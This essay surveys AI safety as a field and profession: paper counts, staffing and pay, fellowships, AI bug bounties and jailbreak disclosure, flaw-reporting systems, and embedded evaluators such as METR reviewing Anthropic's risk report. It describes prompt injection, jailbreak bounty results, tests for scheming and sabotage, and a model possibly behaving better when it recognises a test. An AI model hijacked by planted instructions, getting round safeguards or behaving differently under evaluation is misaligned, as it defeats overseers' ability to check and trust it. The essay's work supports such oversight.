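Evaluation, red teaming and oversight research are part of AI safety, the wider effort to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. AI safety has grown quickly and now pays well, but these three kinds of work make up only about a quarter of the field's papers at the main machine learning conferences.

### From nine papers to 999

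In 2019 the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, together accepted nine papers on AI safety. In 2026 ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999. These figures come from a project that covered all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It also gave each safety paper one of 17 narrower labels.

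| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the project could retrieve had one, or 16%. The project searched for names on a fixed list and probably missed about a tenth of the links, but that is too few to explain the fall. Many researchers who could have worked on something else evidently chose safety, which is better evidence of its standing than the total number of papers. Some may have followed funding or fashion, and others may be doing much the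 same work as before and describing it in safety terms.

The share of accepted papers doesn't show how reviewers regard safety work, because nobody has counted the safety papers they rejected. Safety work is also hard to distinguish from reliability work, particularly for a classifier given only the abstract. And the count leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

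Safety's share of published research may also overstate its share of all research. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out that the leading AI companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models, while many still publish commercially useful safety work.

### Does AI safety prefer attack?

The narrower labels show what the 2,328 safety papers are about:

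| Label | Papers | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | Depends on its use |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 457 | Building or fixing |
| Adversarial robustness (how models cope with inputs designed to fool them) | 298 | Finding and building |
| Red teaming | 286 | Finding |
| Safeguards | 199 | Building |
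| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | Building |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | Finding |
| Monitoring | 53 | Building |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 9 | Building |
| Eight other labels | 150 | Mixed |

The last column is a rough judgement and wasn't part of the project. Evaluation and red teaming together have 341 papers, and oversight research has 226 if it includes monitoring and control. The total, 567, is about 1% of the papers the conferences accepted.

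In research on the security of AI systems, Zhang counted 1.24 attack papers for each defence paper. The closest equivalents in this list are red teaming and safeguards, which have a similar ratio of 1.44 to 1. Adding the other labels can reverse the result. Finding work (red teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations) has 341 papers, and building work (safeguards, scalable oversight, monitoring and control) has 425. Counting every robustness paper as an attack would put finding ahead by 639 to 425, while counting them all as defences would put building ahead by 723 to 341. If alignment training also counted as building, building would lead in either case.

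The robustness papers are hard to divide into attack and defence because the field doesn't separate the two. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines robustness research as including both identifying attacks and defending against them. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* also puts attacks and defences under one heading. It files the detection of dangerous capabilities under red teaming, whereas the 2026 project counts them separately.

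So AI safety as a whole doesn't clearly favor attack the way software security does, although the part most like security research may. The counts can't show which papers won their authors jobs or admiration. They also provide almost no information about repair, since none of the labels is for fixing a flaw that somebody else found.

### How many people do this work?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy, up from 100. The three organisations listed under evaluation (METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute) had about 100 staff between them. The groups listed under control or monitoring had 15, although the AI companies' totals must include some people who do similar work.

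McAleese looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications and made an intuitive guess. Readers soon disputed the results. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that McAleese had revised the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher than the new estimate. McAleese replied that the new count included more organisations and was based on the oversimplified assumption that each had always been its present size.

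A later count differs much more. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, compares the companies' investment in safety roles to "a rounding error". Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the column's figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25 people six months earlier, including those working on governance. OpenAI is unlikely to have grown its safety staff eightfold in six months, so the two counts must use different definitions of a safety job.

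The broadest estimate is "several thousand people", including researchers at universities and large AI companies. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* attributes it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. This estimate seems more consistent with the conference figures. Machine learning papers usually have several authors, so the 999 safety papers of 2026 probably had many more than 600 authors in total, though perhaps few of them work on safety full-time.

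### High pay and a crowded entrance

Evaluators can be well paid. In March 2026 METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertised a research job at between $285,548 and $503,116 a year. Even the lower figure is more than twice the median pay of an American information security analyst. METR says its base salaries are competitive with those of top AI companies, but as a nonprofit it can't offer shares.

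Money has not solved METR's hiring problem. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), says METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the funds, but couldn't find enough suitable people. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, compared with McAleese's estimate of 31 a year earlier.

Demand is also rising elsewhere. LinkedIn's chief executive said that vacancies related to AI safety had grown by 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). The same article lists top advertised salaries of $325,000 for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, $285,000 for an analyst enforcing Anthropic's usage rules and $239,000 for a child-safety strategist at Google. Some of these jobs involve policing what users do with a product, so the 91% figure doesn't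 show how much demand has risen for people who evaluate or monitor models.

Newcomers to the field face a shortage of places. MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced safety researchers, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) reports about 120 offers from a pool of some 2,200 applicants, or 5.5%. For comparison, the European Union's main postdoctoral fellowships accepted 9.6% in their latest round. Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) reports that many researchers consider those fellowships too competitive.

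Low acceptance rates somewhat exaggerate the difficulty of getting a place, because people apply to several programmes. If every applicant tried five programmes that each took 4%, and nobody accepted two places, 20% of applicants would get a place. Applying also takes little effort, and some people don't finish. In 2025 MATS accepted about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application, but 4.3% of those who started it.

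Selection is also fairly unreliable. MATS found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship to how mentors later rated them. The whole application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weakness is expected, because the people accepted differ less from one another than the applicants do. Still, MATS probably turns away many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

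Safety fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical jobs in McAleese's count. Employers are mainly short of senior researchers who can work independently and supervise others, so METR can struggle to hire even while thousands of people are trying to enter the field. More prestige would quickly bring in more beginners, but training more supervisors would take years.

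The fellowships are also a route into the AI companies. MATS pays $5,000 a month and provides housing, meals and a separate computing budget, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026). Rumage (2026) reports in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* that Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week and requires neither publications nor machine learning experience. Anthropic says that more than 80% of its first fellows produced papers and more than 40% then joined the company full-time. Someone who mainly wants to work at a leading AI company therefore has a good reason to apply.

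### A conference track for evaluation

Evaluators also need publications that employers and universities recognise. Machine learning has long given more credit for models than for the data used to train and test them. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI for uses such as health care and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of the people interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with the data causes trouble much later. Sambasivan and colleagues partly blamed the low status of data work, which earned people less recognition than building models.

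In the same year, NeurIPS created a Datasets and Benchmarks Track for work that didn't fit the usual paper about a new algorithm. (A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models.) Submissions roughly doubled each year until they reached 1,820 in 2024, then rose to 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS. In a survey of 851 authors after the 2025 round, a quarter thought the reviewing needed improvement, and some of them complained that reviewers still cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. Of the 155 reviewers who responded, 11% had judged papers without looking at the datasets.

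For 2026 the organisers renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets Track and widened its scope. NeurIPS (2026) now treats evaluation as a research subject in its own right and explicitly includes audits and red teaming. Authors can submit negative results or show that a popular benchmark is misleading, and they don't have to introduce a model or beat an existing score. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, and NeurIPS aims for equally stringent reviews.

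The NeurIPS track gives evaluators their own category at one of the field's most prestigious conferences, whereas the Pwnie Awards reserve no category for defence. The track may still prove less prestigious than the main one, and there seems to be no research on whether employers treat papers from the two tracks alike. The project that classified 55,794 papers set out to cover main-conference papers, so it probably missed this track, and its count of 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations may be too low.

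The new rules help people with new ideas about evaluation more than people who carry out evaluations. A researcher can publish a finding that a test for dangerous behaviour gives the wrong answer, but someone who carefully runs an established test on a company's tenth model of the year still has little to submit.

### Prestigious research or service work?

Some people in the field think safety has all the prestige it needs, or even too much. Barnes is on TIME magazine's 2026 list of the hundred most influential people in AI (TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2026)), though journalists, not fellow researchers, chose the list. One critic of MATS complained in late 2025 that half the fellows couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival, and that the programme increasingly attracted people who wanted well-paid machine learning jobs. A MATS organiser disputed this, saying that most mentors now want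 skilled experimenters. Mentors' average ratings of their fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, which suggests that quality neither collapsed nor improved much. However, the mentors also changed between cohorts, and the ratings may not capture fellows' motives, which were what worried the critic.

The opposing view is that evaluation and monitoring remain a service to the people who build models. The large AI companies separate safety research from the job of putting it into products. The people who put it into products have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work is AI's closest equivalent to writing patches, and outsiders can hardly study it, let alone admire it. Independent evaluators depend on the companies for access to the models they test.

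The best-known evidence for this view comes from OpenAI. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to supervise AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. It had hired eminent people for the team and publicized it widely, so prestige evidently didn't guarantee resources. But this was one company more than two years ago, and a rival, Anthropic, was eager to hire Leike to lead similar work.

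Better evidence would be which job people choose when they have offers from both a safety team and a team making models more capable. There seem to be no public figures on this, or on how many people later move between the two kinds of team. The MATS training program reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. That is encouraging, but it leaves out people who never considered the field, and a safety job at an AI company may be largely product work.

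So far, the evidence of prestige is stronger for safety research than for routine safety work. Similarly, security researchers have higher status than penetration testers. METR pays well for evaluation, but it also publishes influential research, so its staff can earn recognition the way academics do. People who monitor a company's models every day mostly can't, because much of what they see is confidential and there is no incident to report when things go well.

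## Can bounties and credited flaw reports work for AI?

Bounties could give money and a public record of their work to people who find AI flaws but work for neither an AI company nor an evaluator such as METR. Several AI companies now run bounties, but they pay mainly for flaws that resemble security vulnerabilities and for a few very dangerous jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do something its safeguards should block). Most other flaws earn nothing, and finders who want the largest jailbreak rewards have to keep their work secret.

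### What the companies pay for

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, although Anthropic had been rewarding some invited researchers. That month, Anthropic offered them up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, and let them attack safeguards it hadn't yet released. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000.

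OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It also runs a private bounty for biology. In April OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five dangerous questions with a single prompt. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the programme ongoing.

The table lists the two companies' terms, including some secrecy rules reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

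| Programme | Covers | Leaves out | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked or harmful AI agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | Not given at launch | Not given at launch |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty (private) | Universal jailbreaks of biology safeguards | Everything else | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement on all prompts, answers and findings |
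| Anthropic model safety bounty (invitation only) | Universal jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction | Narrower jailbreaks, other subjects | $25,000 in 2025 | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that assist hacking | Other subjects | None | Finder may publish once the timing is agreed |

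An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as reading web pages and sending messages. An attacker can hijack one by planting text that the agent follows as instructions, a technique called prompt injection. OpenAI pays for reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. It may also pay for reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm, if it can take a specific step to fix them.

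*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google sorts attacks through prompts into four categories and that its AI bounty covers three of them. Reports about forbidden content, the fourth category, go elsewhere. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google as saying it rejects jailbreaks because they affect only the session of the user who tries them and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. Google does accept reports of ways to steal a model's design or weights, which are valuable to the company.

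Microsoft has revised its AI terms more often than any other company Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to change how it sets rewards. It has a separate severity table for AI flaws. One of its categories requires an input that produces "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output", which would exclude a dangerous answer that appears only occasionally.

### Six thousand hours of trying

The most detailed public results come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic offered bounty hunters $15,000 to get a model protected by an early version of the filters to answer ten forbidden questions using a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, this version also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

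Anthropic improved its jailbreak defenses and held a week-long public challenge in February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them cleared all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one did so with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000 and published their names. The payments averaged about $15 per hour across all participants' time, but the other 335 people received nothing.

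Thousands of hours of failed attacks gave the filters' builders evidence that their defence worked, and most defenders have no such evidence. But a bounty pays only for successful attacks, so the testers whose failures provide this evidence earn nothing, and fewer testers get paid as the defence improves. A company that wants this evidence regularly would do better to pay testers partly for their time, as clients pay penetration testers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published comparable results from its later private bounties.

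### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues studied how AI companies in general treat reports from outsiders. They took 264 companies with substantial AI products from lists kept by the research firm Gartner, then searched the companies' websites, bounty platforms and the wider web for their policies on such reports. They found 168 policies, 48 of which mentioned AI. Two researchers independently classified 100 passages from those 48 policies. They agreed closely, so one of them classified the rest. The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to the policies up to August 2025.

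Of the 264 companies, 40% offered a bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address. The other 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws at all, though the share was 48% among companies that make their own models. The next table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some common kinds of AI flaw:

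| Kind of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Stealing a model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but they show fairly clearly that companies are much more willing to accept an AI flaw when it breaks an ordinary security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another, than when the harm lies in what the model writes. Eight companies justified exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited the difficulty of reproducing the problem, and only two argued that they couldn't patch it.

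Low pay seems to be less of an obstacle than limited scope. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public information on rewards for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable conventional flaws, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional flaw.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents involving these companies, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such problems. The database relies heavily on press reports, so it probably contains too many newsworthy incidents and too few quiet security failures. Some companies also accept more kinds of reports than their policies suggest. For example, the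 policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI, but its maker still patched a serious prompt injection flaw.

Policies have changed since the study. OpenAI had argued that problems with a model were unsuitable for bounties because they weren't separate vulnerabilities it could fix directly. The bounty it opened in March 2026 covers some of these problems, but still not jailbreaks.

### Reports without replies

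Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, have both tried to report jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the company's model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried the feedback tools in Google's product. The thumbs-down button let them label an answer unsafe but not explain how they had obtained it, and nobody acknowledged the report. A form for reporting illegal content said that submitting it did not guarantee any action. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers and knows people who work at them, so it can at least get them to listen, but the developers still dispute the severity of its findings and decide when to fix them.

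Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that could help make weapons. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose public security bounty pays nothing for jailbreaks, harmful answers or hallucinations but has a policy that gives an email address for reporting them.

The same policy lets people who find flaws in Anthropic's code publish them once both sides agree on the timing. Anthropic will credit them by name if they wish, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Its private jailbreak bounty makes it harder for finders to build a reputation, because they need Anthropic's consent to discuss a jailbreak even after it has been fixed. They may also not be free to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. One potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty wrote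 online that signing such a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask".

Developers have a good reason for some secrecy. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and if it becomes public before they can block it, someone might use it to plan an attack. The test questions and answers can be dangerous too. Anthropic also said it kept its 2025 bounty invitation-only so that it could give participants timely feedback.

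Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous but object to silence that continues after a fix. They would keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let finders describe their work in general terms once the company has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. This seems a sensible compromise, because an employer doesn't need the prompt to appreciate that someone defeated a leading company's biology safeguards. The compromise would work less well if the company could only partly block the jailbreak, because even a general description might then help an attacker.

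They also suspect that companies ignore reports because documenting a warning may give a future plaintiff evidence of negligence, and because admitting that a jailbreak worked is embarrassing. These motives are plausible, but there is no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for either reason.

Anthropic introduced its more open cyber programme after the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's launch, reportedly because of a jailbreak that helped with hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons. Another possible reason is that security researchers already had disclosure rules that a company could adopt, while biologists had no equivalent tradition of publishing ways around a safeguard.

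### Who decides how serious a flaw is?

Developers usually grade jailbreaks themselves, often by standards they don't publish, and they have an incentive to grade them low. Anthropic has drafted a public scale for hacking-related jailbreaks with its industry partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
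- how easily someone could turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A reviewer can raise the resulting grade but can't lower it. This somewhat limits a company's discretion, although its staff can still choose low initial scores.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would rate as serious. The same jailbreak would now rate zero, since every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but it's a poor way to award credit, because a company could turn a serious finding into a minor one by waiting until other tools could find the same flaw. Grading each jailbreak as of the day its finder reported it would avoid this.

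### Permission to test a chatbot

Researchers may also fear punishment for looking for flaws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws. The threat is serious because someone without an account can't easily test the product. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research may not help, because a test for bias or dangerous advice may not count as security research.

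In Piao and colleagues' study, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI included some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. But when a policy excludes jailbreaks, a tester can't be sure that its legal protection covers jailbreaking.

HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard promise for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over the testing. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, it protects people who test for unintended outputs and ways around safeguards, but it doesn't change what the company's bounty covers. A researcher could therefore have permission to look for jailbreaks and still receive no bounty for finding one.

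HackerOne's announcement of its AI safe harbour named no adopters, and there seems to be no public list. New programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, had probably not adopted the AI version by May 2026, when the field for it was blank in the records of Anthropic's bounty. The field was also blank for an older programme that Anthropic (2026) closed that month, although that programme did have HackerOne's general safe harbour.

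Anthropic instead makes its own promise, under which it alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne advises against giving one side that power. OpenAI also relies on outside testers it selects and commissions, some for as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reports. This arrangement gives the chosen testers clear permission but does little for anyone else who notices a problem.

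### One flaw, three chatbots

Researchers have proposed a system that would take reports from such strangers. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a plan by 34 authors for standard flaw reports, published rules for testers, bounties with a broader scope and a centre to coordinate disclosure. *FLARE-AI* turns part of the plan into working software. Its developers consulted 49 experts and compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports.

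Suppose a pharmacist notices that chatbots from three companies sometimes recommend too much medicine for a child when a parent asks in Portuguese. Under the proposed system, she would first read each company's rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do. The companies would promise not to take legal action against her if she followed those rules.

Next she would measure how often the problem occurs, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. Say she asks it 200 times and gets a dangerous dose 30 times. The failure rate is 15%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 21%. Longpre and Appel recommend including such figures in reports about a model's answers, which would help a developer tell a recurring flaw from a single odd answer. A chatbot that gets a dose wrong 15% of the time is plainly dangerous, even though the flaw would fall short of OpenAI's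 50% test for hijacked agents if that test applied here.

She would then open FLARE-AI's form, which begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs those reports elsewhere. She would answer no to all three, and the form would skip its questions about attackers. She could fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. Details such as the model's version and whether she used a website or an app would help the developers reproduce the flaw.

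The form would suggest recipients, and she could send one report to all three developers and to public databases. Without the form, she would have to contact each company herself. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to report it separately to each organisation.

The coordination centre that Longpre and Appel propose would look for anyone else affected, such as the maker of a health app that uses one of the models. It would also set a publication date for sensitive flaws and consider requests for more time. No such centre exists yet, but FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC.

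Security researchers have tried prototypes of FLARE-AI on real flaws, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse its ability to send reports widely. Bad AI-written reports wasted a lot of time even when each went only to curl's maintainers, and a form that sends one to dozens of organisations could waste far more. Requiring a measured failure rate might discourage careless senders, though a dishonest one could invent the figure.

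### Whose name goes on the record?

The pharmacist could get credit when someone publishes the flaw, but FLARE-AI can't guarantee this because it keeps no central store of reports. Any public credit has to come from the companies or databases that receive the reports.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a more definite plan. They want an independent clearing house to check reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company. After the period of secrecy, it would help finders publish their work under their own names and pay them from a fund supported by the developers. A shared fund suits flaws like the pharmacist's, since she wouldn't have to persuade three companies separately to pay. But their plan mainly covers jailbreaks, so an ordinary dosing error might not qualify.

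None of these plans includes much about crediting the people who make the repairs. The clearing house would publish how long each model's flaws took to fix, which could help engineers argue for more staff, much as Project Zero's figures do in software. It wouldn't name the engineer who found a way to correct the doses without making the chatbot refuse ordinary medical questions. An AI record could include the CVE format's roles for fixers from the start.

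AI also lacks a single widely recognised list for such records. Ordinary vulnerabilities in AI products can receive CVE numbers. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts flaws specific to AI, and the AI Incident Database records harms after they happen. It contained 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, while the CVE list gained more than 48,000 entries in 2025 alone. Incidents and vulnerabilities are different things, so this is only a rough comparison of scale.

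Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the developers' own reporting channels, and that even fewer knew about bodies such as CERT/CC. There seems to be no evidence that employers or reviewers look for AVID entries the way some look for CVEs. Many people who want recognition for a jailbreak post it on X, where they can get it much faster.

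## Can regulation and guaranteed access turn AI evaluation into a profession?

Outsiders need only a user account to find a jailbreak and post it on X, but they need the AI company to grant them further access if they want to test whether an unreleased model is dangerous, or whether the company would notice it misbehaving. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI started to give a few outsiders this kind of access, while politicians argued over whether the law should require it.

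### What a profession would need

AI evaluation already provides jobs, but five things would make it a profession. The first is guaranteed demand, so that the work doesn't stop when a company loses interest. Evaluators also need access to models and company records, and enough independence to report bad news. They need the right to publish, because they can't warn the public or build a reputation with secret findings. Finally, they need protection from dismissal when a finding is unwelcome.

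Evaluators' access and independence depend largely on who employs them. In-house evaluators work for the company that makes the model, so they see the most, but the company can dismiss them. Contracted evaluators work for an outside firm that the company pays, and the firm can lose the client. Independent evaluators get their funding elsewhere and choose their own questions, but they can't see much without the company's consent.

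METR, the nonprofit that times people and AI systems on the same tasks, is the best-known independent evaluator. It relies on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating them. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, so its ties to the companies are not financial.

Outside testing has usually begun when a model is nearly finished. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists tests of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Apollo also wants outsiders to assess the training itself. That would require much more access, because the outsiders would need to follow the company's decisions as staff made them.

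### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools.

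Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to read this material and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic can require some redactions, but it can't veto what they publish, as Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

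Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, which is far more than METR has raised. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic itself thinks the money should come from a shared fund or a government, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), but neither kind of funding exists yet.

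OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. Goodfire is a start-up that studies what happens inside models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a competitor partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. This conflict of interest differs from Accenture's and probably makes Goodfire less likely to flatter OpenAI.

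The companies keep different powers over what the evaluators publish:

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto and redaction |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Redaction, but no veto |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's team | More control than over METR |
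| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

An evaluator whose work is subject to a veto can still publish criticism, as METR's October review showed. The power to delay publication also matters, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has released it.

### What METR found

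Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether its models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic makes eight claims to argue that the risk was low. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that monitoring, restricted test environments and reviews of AI-written code would probably prevent a catastrophe from the remaining kinds of misalignment.

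Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Limited capabilities also become less reassuring as models improve.

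METR could make one of its criticisms only because it had access to Anthropic's internal report. That report included examples that the public version left out, and these persuaded Jurkovic and colleagues that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way of knowing it.

METR agreed to the review before the October announcement, worked only from the internal report and called the result "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to stop publication or remove passages but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

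Earlier reviews suggest that METR can also get a company to improve its argument. In March METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. It admitted that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. In both cases METR reviewed a second version and expected Anthropic to revise the public one.

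METR's influence is similar to that of a respected academic reviewer and weaker than that of a bank supervisor. METR can say that a safety case is inadequate, but it can't order Anthropic to repair it or to stop using the model in the meantime. Like a researcher who reports a software vulnerability, METR depends on someone else to fix the weaknesses it finds.

### More access, more redaction

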